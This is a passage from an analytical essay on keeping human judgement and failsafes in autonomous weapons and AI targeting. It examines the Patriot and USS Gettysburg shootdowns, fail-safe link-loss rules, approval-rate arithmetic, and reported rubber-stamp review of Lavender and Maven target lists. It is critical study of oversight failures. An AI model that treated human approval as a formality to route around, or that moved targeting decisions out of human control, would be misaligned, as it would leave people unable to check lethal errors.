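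Ramos thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions between the reports, but he wants a person to make the decision. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and he thinks only a human can judge which. His own case is weak evidence for this. He used human judgement, and it failed because every source supported the same conclusion. A machine with the same reports might have fired too. The case is better evidence for the value of having someone answer for a decision, as Ramos did when he immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

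In 2025 the *Harvard National Security Journal* published a symposium on Heller's article. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, deny that the critics' case depends on soldiers being good. They argue that the laws of war were written for flawed human beings and rely on people who understand what it means to kill. They also accuse Heller of comparing real soldiers with an ideal machine. He had cited one company's figure of 94.78 per cent accuracy in recognising objects and another's claim of nearly 95 per cent for a weapon detector. The second figure came from a promotional video for a product designed for places such as shopping malls and hotels.

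Even if such an accuracy figure held up in war, it would mean little unless one also knew how many of the people in view were fighters. Suppose a detector is right 95 per cent of the time about both armed and unarmed people, and scans a crowd of 1,000 in which ten are armed. It will flag nine or ten of the armed people and about 50 of the unarmed ones, so roughly five out of six people it flags will be unarmed. A human guard with the same accuracy would do no better.

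In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, his reply to the symposium, Heller accepts that companies exaggerate, but he wants to compare machines and soldiers one situation at a time. He thinks machines may soon do better than soldiers in the air and at sea, but may take decades to do so in close fighting in dense cities, if they ever do. A state that wants to use an autonomous weapon would have to show that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would in that situation. He asks what moral objection could remain if the machine killed fewer civilians.

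Sparrow had given one answer in 2016, arguing that a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters cannot excuse it by saying that other soldiers kill three. The soldier is still at fault, but that does not show that a commander should choose the method that kills three, which is the choice Heller asks about. Filler adds that a commander who rejects a more discriminating weapon to avoid personal guilt accepts deaths that the weapon could have prevented.

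Bo's objection weakens Heller's position more. She points out that armed forces mostly plan to use people and machines together, so the accuracy of either alone may be a poor guide to the team's accuracy. She also asks how anyone can compare machine and human errors when there are no good statistics on human targeting errors. Heller calls this concern legitimate but thinks laboratory studies and records of soldiers' shooting accuracy can partly fill the gap. If they cannot, his own test becomes very hard to pass, because a state cannot show that its weapon performs as well as soldiers without knowing the soldiers' error rate.

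The test also covers only compliance with the law. By Scharre's account, a machine that complied perfectly would have shot the girl. Heller answers that sparing lawful targets can do unintended harm, and that the emotions that come with compassion do more harm still. He may be right on balance, but nobody has counted how often soldiers spare people they could lawfully kill, or compared this with how often they kill in anger. A force could also keep some of the benefit of mercy, with less risk of revenge, by letting a person refuse any attack the machine proposes but not letting them order one it has ruled out.

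Heller, Sparrow and Ramos are opponents in this debate, but all three think autonomous weapons could work at sea or in the air, and all doubt that they could work in a city where fighters hide among civilians. They mainly disagree about whether the obstacle in cities is permanent.

### Judging early or at the last moment

A commander can decide hours before an attack which types of target a weapon may attack, in what area and for how long. Heller thinks the commander has then decided to kill whomever the weapon kills, because the weapon only carries out rules that people gave it. Filler agrees that the commander has delegated carrying out the decision but kept the responsibility. Schwarz and Renic object that nobody can know in advance every target such a weapon will attack, which Heller admits. They doubt that setting the weapon's rules involves enough human judgement about each death.

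The best argument for making a moral judgement early is that the commander can make it well. At headquarters, the commander may have hours to think, lawyers to consult and rested staff, while Ramos had to decide in the middle of a firefight. But early judgement requires a predictable weapon. Filler suggests that a simple system whose behaviour the commander understands may be ethically better than a more sophisticated one that nobody can predict.

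The best argument for waiting is that some of the most important facts emerge only at the last moment. Nobody at headquarters could have known that a small girl would walk around Scharre's position with a radio. The crew over Serbia discovered the church only seconds before impact.

How much an early decision can cover differs between the four judgements:

| Judgement | What a commander can settle early | What can overturn it |
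|---|---|---|
| Lawful target | Types of equipment that only the enemy uses | Friendly troops capture the equipment |
| Excessive harm | A limit on civilian deaths for a target of known value | Civilians arrive, or the target loses its value |
| Surrender or wounds | Very little, unless the target has no crew | The crew give up or can no longer fight |
| Lawful but wrong | Exceptions that somebody has already thought of | A case that nobody foresaw |

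A target can lose its value without visibly changing. Destroying a bridge may be worth a great deal while an enemy column is approaching it and very little once the column has crossed, even if the number of villagers on the bridge is the same both times.

Shorter permissions reduce some of these risks. Suppose a commander lets drones attack rocket launchers in a valley whose inhabitants have left, and families come back at random, on average one every ten hours. The chance that at least one family returns is about 18 per cent during a two-hour permission and about 3 per cent during a twenty-minute one. The commander can still cover two hours by renewing the shorter permission five times, but this helps only if someone checks the valley before each renewal.

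No practical time limit solves the problem of surrender, because a launcher's crew can raise their hands seconds before a drone arrives. When the target is an incoming missile, there is no one to surrender, and a commander can make nearly all of the moral judgement beforehand. When the target is a person on foot, someone must be able to see what that person is doing just before the weapon strikes. If jamming or distance makes this impossible, the force can limit the weapon to targets with no one inside.

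### What a person needs in order to judge

An assessor should call someone a moral agent only if that person has information about the case, time to consider it, authority to refuse without penalty, and a duty to answer for the result. Someone can be present at the right moment and appear to be in control even if the system fails to provide one or more of these.

A screen that shows a conclusion without the reasons for it does not give the operator enough information. Filler imagines an algorithm that has learned in cities to classify certain behaviour as hostile, though the same behaviour may be ordinary in the countryside. An operator who sees only a red box marked "hostile" cannot notice the difference, even though the software is working as designed. To judge an attack, the operator needs to see what the people on the screen are doing, and to know who else is nearby and what the attack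 would achieve.

Requests for a decision can arrive faster than an officer can consider them, even when no single request is urgent. Suppose an officer needs four minutes to consider a request for a strike, and a request arrives every three minutes. Twenty arrive in an hour, and the officer can consider fifteen properly. The officer must delay the other five or approve them without much thought. If software produces the requests, their number can grow much faster than the number of officers.

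Authority is harder to check, because the rules may allow a refusal that nobody dares to make. If an approval takes one click and a refusal takes a twenty-minute report, tired people will approve more. People will also approve more if promotion depends on the number of targets destroyed. Filler describes scenarios in which software moves from supporting decisions to making them, and commanders become "liability-bearing bottlenecks" who take the blame for decisions but have little real say in them. An assessor should ask how often people have refused and what happened to them afterwards. Scharre's team could spare the girl partly because they made the decision themselves on the spot.

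Senior leaders may feel that software has made an attack technically correct and that they need not regard it as their own decision, which Filler calls a "moral car wash". Good records do not prevent this loss of answerability, because a log can record who pressed the button but not whether that person had a real choice.

The blame can also fall on someone too junior. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people blame a human for the behaviour of an automated system that the human had little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology. An *Observer* column, *Moral crumple zones*, gives as examples the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France airliner and the safety driver of an Uber test car.

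The supervisor of an automatic gun could easily join them. Suppose the supervisor has 8 seconds to veto a shot but needs 10.5 to understand what is on the screen, and the gun shoots down a friendly helicopter. The log will record that the supervisor had a veto and did not use it. But the important decisions belonged to the commander who selected automatic mode and the officials who accepted a gun that left only 8 seconds. Ramos, by contrast, had the authority to hold fire and chose not to, so it made sense for him to take responsibility.

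### Moral injury

People may also blame themselves for things they could not control. Moral injury is lasting damage to the conscience of someone who commits, witnesses or fails to prevent an act that violates their own moral beliefs. Its signs include guilt, shame, loss of trust and, in some cases, self-harm. Scharre suggests that fewer soldiers would presumably suffer moral injury if autonomous weapons did the killing, though he also thinks somebody should bear the moral burden of war.

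Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, doubts that soldiers would escape feeling responsible so easily. He compares them to the philosopher Bernard Williams's truck driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own and still feels a responsibility that a bystander would not. Soldiers can also grow attached to machines. Bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan named their robots and held something like funerals for them, and a few soldiers risked their lives to protect one. Someone who thinks of a robot as a teammate, or as part of themselves, may feel guilty if it kills a civilian.

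Alexander presents this as a theory, and the available evidence tests it only indirectly. He cites a study by Otto and Webber that found no significant difference in the rates of mental-health diagnoses between drone pilots and pilots who fly aboard their aircraft. A review he also cites found more psychiatric symptoms in drone crews. These findings suggest that distance from the battlefield does not protect people's mental health, but they cannot show what happens when a machine makes the decision, because drone crews still make it themselves.

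Taking the decision away from operators could even make the harm worse. Alexander quotes the ethicist Jai Galliott, who suggests that operators may suffer moral injury when a system limits their power to ensure that an attack is just. A force that gives someone a live picture of an attack but no way to stop it exposes that person to possible moral injury without benefiting from their moral judgement.

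## Making a person able to stop the system when it fails

A way to abort an attack lets people act on their conscience and stop a weapon that is attacking the wrong targets. People in this failsafe role often miss the first mistake. Scharre points out that even someone who approves every shot may not realise that a system is failing until it has hit something. They can still stop the system before it makes many more mistakes.

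### How much harm a failing system can do

A system's damage potential, the harm it can do before a person corrects a failure, depends partly on the type of system and where it operates. A self-driving car is less hazardous on a closed track than in a crowded street, and a robot with a taser is less hazardous than one with 2,000-pound bombs. For weapons, Scharre also considers how fast they fire, how much ammunition they carry and how far they can travel.

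He compares two weapons that home in on enemy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar whose position the crew already knows or suspects. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. Each can destroy only one target, but if a fault made both mistake civilian transmitters for enemy radars, the Harpy would be much more likely to find one. A reusable drone with the same fault and six missiles could make the mistake six times. Fifty such drones could make it 300 times, because they would share the same faulty software. Soldiers make mistakes too, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same one in the same way.

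A person can reduce the harm by shortening the time to correction. Suppose a gun fires every 15 seconds under a supervisor who needs 60 seconds to notice a fault and halt it. The gun will make about four wrong engagements after the fault begins. Now suppose the gun has to wait for approval before each shot, and the operator has a chance p of recognising a wrong target and shutting the gun down. The chance of exactly k wrong shots is (1 − p)^k × p, which gives an average of (1 − p)/p:

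| Chance of catching each error | Average number of wrong engagements | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.25 | Almost zero |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 11% |

An approver who catches one error in five is therefore no better on average than the slow supervisor, and sometimes much worse. If the gun fires every s seconds and a supervisor takes h seconds to halt it, approval does better only when p, the approver's chance of catching an error, is greater than s/(s + h). For a gun that fires every five seconds, that threshold drops from 0.2 to about 0.08, but an operator with five seconds to check each target will also catch fewer errors.

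The formula assumes that every shot gives the operator a fresh and equal chance to notice the fault, which is often untrue. Suppose four faults in five are so obvious that the operator always stops them before the first shot, and the rest are invisible on the operator's screen. The operator still catches 80 per cent of faults, but an invisible one continues until the gun runs out of ammunition. If it carries enough for 20 engagements, the average rises from 0.25 to 0.2 × 20 = 4. The assumption can also be too pessimistic. If a pilot radios that the gun has just fired at a friendly aircraft, the operator will look much harder at the next target.

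### The Patriot shootdowns

Sharkey blames hurried vetoes for the shootdowns of two friendly aircraft by American Patriot missiles in 2003, but investigators found more complicated causes. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, describes many of them in *Patriot Wars* (2017). The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly, and its software handled ambiguous objects poorly. When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, crews were told not to use automatic mode. The Army trusted the system much more after 1991, when it seemed to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles.

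On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen, after the battery's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that attacks radars. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a radar's query with a coded signal, should have revealed the mistake but was not working. FlightGlobal (2004) reports a suspected power failure that the Tornado's crew could not see. According to Scharre, the Patriot needed a person's approval to fire, and the operator gave it.

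The UK defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The Ministry of Defence listed contributory factors including the Patriot's criteria for classifying missiles, its rules of engagement, its crew's training and the "autonomous" operation of the battery. "Autonomous" here means that the battery was working on its own, not that it fired by itself. The US inquiry found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

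Commanders then put the launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". This step was meant to allow a second look. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile, and the officer directing the battle ordered the launchers to ready. Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and its missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

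In Hawley's account there was no ballistic missile. Radar interference had created a false track, and the interceptor's own seeker found the jet instead. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the official US summary was that the battery had mistaken the jet itself for a missile and that its headquarters had repeated the mistake. Better classification software might have prevented the error in the official version, but it would not have helped an officer whose routine order to get ready had become an order to fire. The standby rule had caused that change, although it was itself a safeguard.

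Both supporters and critics of human approval can use these cases. People took part in both launches and did not prevent either. But Scharre argues that people did prevent mass fratricide, the killing of many friendly troops. He thinks the cause of the F/A-18's loss was too unusual to recur, but that other aircraft could easily have been shot down as the Tornado was if no one had been able to halt the system. Two days after the Tornado's loss (one day in Scharre's chronology), a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it.

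The record supports him in part. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence, and they launched no more missiles in that campaign. However, it was commanders who stopped the shootdowns, by changing the rules afterwards, and their first change did not prevent the second loss. They had days to act because American Patriots made only 11 engagements in the campaign. If the system had been firing every 15 seconds, a change of rules would have come too late.

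Stopping the Patriots also removed a defence that worked. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that the Patriots had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, at least eight of them successfully. Hawley calls it lucky that no more missiles came.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. It judged that the largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) shows why adding another approval step would not have been enough. Tests had already revealed that the Patriot misclassified aircraft, but the training did not cover this and taught crews to react quickly and trust the system "without question". An operator trained this way is unlikely to stop a wrong shot, even if every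 shot needs approval.

### Checks that do not share the machine's faults

The Army developed C-RAM, a gun that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, after the Patriot shootdowns. Scharre says its software can mark no-fire sectors around friendly aircraft more precisely and reliably than a person could, but an operator still checks each shot.

An operator is a better safeguard when their information doesn't come from the same source as the software's. Suppose that when a helicopter is in the line of fire, the software fails to mark it once in 1,000 times, and the operator overlooks one unmarked helicopter in five. If the two errors are independent, the gun will fire towards a helicopter once in 5,000 such cases. But if the software failed because the radar had lost the helicopter, the operator's screen won't show it either, and the rate will stay at one in 1,000. A camera pointing along the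 barrel or a call to the control tower would be a better check than a second look at the same screen.

The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov used knowledge that his computer lacked to recognize a false alarm. On 26 September 1983, a new early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Petrov had orders to report any attack to his superiors, but he reported a malfunction instead because he thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The satellites had in fact mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Scharre writes that an autonomous system in Petrov's place would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do.

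Petrov's case shows what a person can contribute, but not how reliably. He did not have to stop a weapon, and nobody knows how his superiors would have reacted to a report of an attack. His reasoning would also have failed in other false alarms that Scharre describes. In 1980, a faulty computer chip led American commanders to believe that 2,200 Soviet missiles were coming, a plausible number for a first strike. In 1995, Russian officers detected a single rocket carrying instruments to study the northern lights. The small number did not reassure them, because one missile could have been meant to blind their satellites before a larger attack. President Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase in front of him before they identified the rocket as harmless.

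In a different false alarm in 1979, someone left a training tape in an American warning computer, and officers thought a Soviet attack had begun until early-warning radars showed that it had not. A force can repeat this check by installing a second kind of sensor and requiring the officer to consult it. It then depends less on the officer on duty doubting the alarm, as Petrov did.

### The USS Gettysburg

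In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, even though the ship's crew had several sources of information. The ship was defending an aircraft carrier against Houthi drones and missiles, and its crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. They mistook two jets returning to the carrier for enemy missiles. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship fired at both within about a minute. The first jet's two crew members ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

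The crew should have had several ways to recognise the jets. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes how these failed together. The ship's IFF system was not working properly, and the people on watch did not know. The data link that shares aircraft positions had repeatedly broken down. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead also had problems. If an aircraft gives no IFF reply, it may be an enemy, or the ship's equipment may be broken. A display for a person acting as a failsafe therefore has to show both what each check has found and whether that check is working.

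Air Force Times reports that somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. At a missile a minute, the ship could have fired about five in that time. The first person on the carrier group's staff to notice a problem was its lawyer, who saw that a supposed enemy missile was marked as a friendly aircraft. Someone outside the firing team may spot an error first, so people in other posts, including the pilots under fire, need a direct way to halt a launch.

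Task & Purpose reports that the investigation held the captain responsible and called the decision to fire imprudent, but also found that action at several levels could have prevented it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members speaking up when they see a mistake. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group.

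The Navy also discovered that the IFF fault was not limited to cruisers. The War Zone quotes an officer who called the problem "across the board" and reports that the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting the combat system. This is what Scharre means by adding up the damage potential of identical systems, since a fault that endangered two jets near one ship could have endangered aircraft near many others.

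### Lost contact, cut-offs and pauses

Crews can fix little of this during a fight. ARI argues that the conditions for oversight are largely settled by the time a force starts using a system, and *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the Patriot shootdowns and other military accidents to how forces buy and develop software. The specification should therefore state how a person will stop the weapon, starting with what the weapon does if that person loses contact with it.

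Scharre describes three possible rules for an uncrewed vehicle that has lost its link:

| Rule | Targets that people have already approved | Lethal self-defence | New targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail safe | Attacks them | No | No |
| Fail dangerous | Attacks them | Limited and proportionate | No |
| Fail deadly | Attacks them | Yes | Attacks them |

The right choice depends on what an enemy could gain by jamming. If a drone fails safe, an enemy can jam its link and shoot it down without risk of return fire. If it fails deadly, jamming cuts it off from its supervisor, and a faulty drone can keep attacking until it runs out of missiles. A drone that fails dangerous can defend itself, but it may mistake a flare or a lost civilian aircraft for an attack. Scharre thinks limited self-defence may sometimes be justified, but doubts that forces need uncrewed vehicles that attack new targets on their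 own. During a crisis in peacetime, failing safe is usually the better choice, because losing a drone is less serious than starting a war.

A drone that fails safe may still do harm, for example by attacking an approved target after a bus has stopped next to it. A time limit on each approval would reduce this risk. If approvals expire after ten minutes, a drone that loses contact 25 minutes before reaching its target will turn back.

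For a gun that defends a ship, stopping after a failure may be more dangerous than continuing to fire. If the control console fails during a missile attack and the gun stops, the ship could be lost. Scharre accepts that "failing deadly", or continuing to fire after a failure, may sometimes put friendly forces at less risk overall. A designer could allow the gun to keep firing only at fast objects coming directly towards the ship, and only for a few minutes.

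Scharre thinks it would usually be a mistake to cut a weapon's radio link to keep hackers from using it. Malicious software can also get in during maintenance, and without a link nobody could regain control.

A wired connection avoids jamming, and a physical cut-off protects against software faults. The supervised automatic weapons that Scharre surveyed in 2016 were on crewed ships, bases and vehicles, where operators could reach the weapon and disable it. A remote supervisor can only send a stop command through software, and the same hack that made the weapon attack the wrong targets could also block the command. The cut-off should therefore interrupt the power or firing circuit directly, and it has to be within reach. If a sailor needs 40 seconds to get to the switch, a gun that fires every 15 seconds will attack the wrong target two or three more times before the sailor arrives.

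A cut-off can't stop a missile that is already in the air. That takes a separate abort command, which the Patriot had. The Army's board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer in the F/A-18 case for not using it, but Hawley thinks the board was judging with hindsight. An abort command helps only if the officer learns something after the launch that gives a reason to use it.

Pauses between engagements are another safeguard. Scharre compares a person who approves each shot to a stock exchange's circuit breakers, because the person stops one failure from leading straight to the next. An automatic weapon can also have pauses. If the gun that fires every 15 seconds must wait a minute after every two shots, the supervisor who needs 60 seconds to halt it will do so after two wrong engagements instead of four.

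A pause that ends when the operator presses a button offers little protection if the operator is unlikely to notice the fault, because the operator will keep restarting a faulty gun. If the gun makes two wrong engagements before each pause, it will make an average of 2/0.8 = 2.5 when the operator has a 0.8 chance of noticing the fault at each pause, and 2/0.2 = 10 when the chance is 0.2. Pauses also leave a ship undefended during a missile attack. They suit weapons whose targets can wait, but a ship's gun may need a crew member who can cancel the pause.

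### When errors are rare

Scharre argues that even a very reliable weapon needs these precautions, using the example of an error rate of one in 10,000, which many officials would consider safe. If the weapon encounters friendly forces a million times during a campaign, it will attack them about 100 times. A person acting as a failsafe who catches 80 per cent of these errors would reduce the number to about 20.

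The Patriot's error rate can look very high or very low, depending on what the errors are divided by. Two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, so the Patriots shot down about one flight in 20,000. The Defense Science Board estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make the error rate lower than one in a million. An assessor should ask what an error rate is a fraction of and how many chances for error there will be in a campaign.

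Such rates are also hard to know in advance. Scharre recalls that before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at around one in 100, while managers put it at around one in 100,000. Fewer than 100 flights after Challenger, NASA lost Columbia. Even a test of 10,000 encounters without an error would not prove that a weapon's error rate is below one in 10,000, because a weapon with exactly that rate would pass 37 per cent of the time.

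Wrong engagements are very rare for any one crew. In 2003, about 60 Patriot batteries served for 30 days, a total of 1,800 battery-days, and made two wrong engagements. At that rate, an average crew would face one about every two and a half years of continuous combat. Across the whole force, these errors happen often enough to justify having a person who can stop the system, but each person in that role may never have seen a real failure before.

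### Whether a rarely needed rescuer can rescue

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this problem famous in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they do not know how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. They also ask people to watch for failures, which people do badly when failures are rare. Because skills fade without practice, better automation also leaves operators less prepared to take over when it fails.

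Much of the Patriot's history fits this argument. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers controlling Patriot fire had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". A general at the Army's air-defence centre asked how a crew could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley replies that expecting this of anyone is unrealistic. He says current systems are in a "dangerous middle ground", too unreliable to work without people but automatic enough to make people poor at stepping in.

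The strongest counterexamples offer little evidence about a supervisor whose machine has been right for two years. The crew who spared the church in Serbia were steering their missile by hand, so they were already paying attention and did not have to take over from a machine. Petrov was watching a new system that he had reason to doubt.

Freedburg (2017) blames deaths involving Patriot missiles, Tesla cars and Airbus jets on people who could not switch quickly enough from watching a computer to directing it. His explanation fits Air France Flight 447 better than the Patriot cases. In 2009, ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. They recognised the loss of speed readings within 11 seconds, while the plane was still flying normally, but then made a series of errors that stalled it. All 228 people aboard died. The Patriot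 operator who approved the shot at the Tornado needed no flying skill to prevent it, only to refuse approval.

Bainbridge's objection is weaker for a gun than for an aircraft. A pilot has to keep the aircraft flying after the automation fails, but a gun's supervisor can usually make it safe by turning it off. Lost manual skill therefore matters less, although the supervisor still has to notice the fault. The objection is stronger when turning the gun off is also dangerous. During a missile attack, the supervisor has to decide which targets are real while the ship remains exposed, and years of only watching the system have eroded the skill needed to do that.

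More training can help if it teaches judgement. The Army's inquiry criticised Patriot training for teaching "rote drills" instead, and Hawley wants crews to practise on difficult cases until they learn when to distrust the system. He admits that the extreme situations in which crews are most needed are hard to simulate. The Army added exercises based on the 2003 shootdowns, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. Soldiers also moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient.

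Some organisations do stay alert to rare failures. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced SUBSAFE, a strict programme of checks on submarine design, materials and construction. By 2003, when an admiral testified about the programme, the Navy had never lost a submarine certified under it. Scharre doubts that every force with autonomous weapons could match this record. SUBSAFE also works mainly by preventing failures, so its record is not evidence that a crew can stay ready to correct them.

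Giving operators regular manual work can make it easier for them to step in when the system fails. An operator who classifies some targets by hand every day will know what a normal radar picture looks like and may notice sooner when it changes. The operator will also make some mistakes that the software would have avoided. Those mistakes are acceptable on a quiet day, when there is time to correct them, but not during a missile attack.

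## Keeping a real decision when software proposes the targets

A decision-support system does not fire weapons, so its mistakes do harm only when people act on them, and a crew cannot make it safe by cutting the power to a gun. The officer who approves its proposals may be the last person with time to catch a wrong one, but usually learns about each target from the software that proposed it.

Commanders quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* distinguish AI that supports the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, from AI that controls it. A long list of targets makes this distinction less clear. If software picks 100 buildings out of 10,000 and an officer rejects five, the officer has made the final decision about every strike, but the software did most of the choosing by excluding the other 9,900 buildings.

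### Where a mistake can enter and who can catch it

Each step from the data to the strike allows different mistakes:

| Step | A mistake that can enter | Who could catch it | Can the approver see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | A record lists a building as a barracks after it has become a school | An analyst who compares old and new satellite images | Only if the screen shows the record's date and a recent image |
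| Proposing a candidate | Software takes the new owner of a fighter's old phone for the fighter | An analyst with a second source | No, if the screen shows the link as a fact |
| Ranking | A high score depends on one weak clue | Someone who can open the evidence behind the score | Only if the screen shows that evidence |
| Approving | An officer misreads the estimate of civilian deaths | A lawyer or a second officer | Yes |
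| Striking | A family arrives after the approval | Aircrew, or anyone with a live picture and a way to abort | Only if the officer keeps watching |

An approval screen typically shows a name or a place, a score and perhaps a picture. It can look the same whether the record is a week old or ten years old, and whether the phone still belongs to a fighter or he has sold it to someone else. Adding more approvers does not help if they all rely on the same outdated record.

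### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel's army has used two systems of this kind in Gaza. Gospel proposes buildings to attack, and Lavender marks people. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in an interview published in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new machine produced 100 a day. A team that deals with one target at a time would have about a week for each at the old rate and about 14 minutes at the new rate.

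Most of what is publicly known about Lavender comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that at its peak it had marked about 37,000 people. Early in the war, the army checked several hundred of them by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. The officers said the army then let staff adopt Lavender's lists without examining the data behind them.

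One officer reported spending 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day, and said they had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The main check was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women fighters.

That check could catch few of the errors the officers described. Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil-defence workers, fighters' relatives, men who shared a fighter's name, and people using a fighter's old phone. Suppose it marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 20 of those 100 are women. The check removes the 20 women and leaves 80 errors among 980 people, so the error rate drops only from 10 to about 8 per cent.

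In a reply printed in *The Guardian*, the army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. It said analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the definitions in international law and the army's own directives.

Both accounts could be largely true, because the reply describes what the rules required and the officers described what they did. The officers are anonymous, and six people cannot speak for every unit. But a rule requiring an independent examination does not show that one took place. Logs of how long each approval took and how many targets the analysts refused would settle much of the dispute.

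A shortage of analysts would not fully explain a 20-second check. At that rate, one officer could check all 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour days. Fifty officers could have spent 20 minutes on each name and finished in about a month. Fighters move around, so the army may have only a short time to strike one, but it can check someone's identity before it finds them.

According to the officers, the approver did not fully perform any of the three roles. Aircraft hit the chosen house whether or not the approver looked closely, so the approver was not an essential operator. As a failsafe, the approver could catch only one kind of error. With twenty seconds and no access to the evidence, the approver could not make a moral judgement about the case. That judgement was made mostly by whoever accepted an error rate of 10 per cent and, by the officers' account, allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each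 junior fighter in the first weeks of the war. The army said it weighs the expected civilian harm of each attack individually. If analysts did examine every target, as the army says, they were moral agents and failsafes, and Lavender only saved them some searching.

### A thousand targets in a day

When the United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, it had the Maven Smart System, which does similar work for far more staff. The software company Palantir built the system, which grew out of Project Maven. It brings intelligence from many sources onto one screen, where staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that an Army team of 20 used it to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003.

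US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials as saying that the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. DefenseScoop also quotes him as saying that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

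A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If ten reviewers work in parallel around the clock, each has a little over 14 minutes per target. If five are intelligence officers and five are lawyers, and every target has to pass one of each, each reviewer has about seven minutes per target.

These figures cover only the review done on that day. Armed forces prepare many targets months or years before a war, so each target may have had much more attention in total. Suppose staff had fully reviewed 800 of the 1,000 beforehand. If those needed no further work, ten reviewers could spend 72 minutes on each of the other 200. But buildings change, so somebody should confirm that each prepared target still matches its record. If each check takes ten minutes, the reviewers have 32 minutes for each new target.

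The first day was also unusual. The average over the 38 days was about 340 targets a day, which would have given ten reviewers 42 minutes per target. It is impossible to tell from these figures whether anyone rushed a particular strike. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow.

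### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. What went wrong is still disputed, and the evidence comes from official bodies, unnamed officials and the companies.

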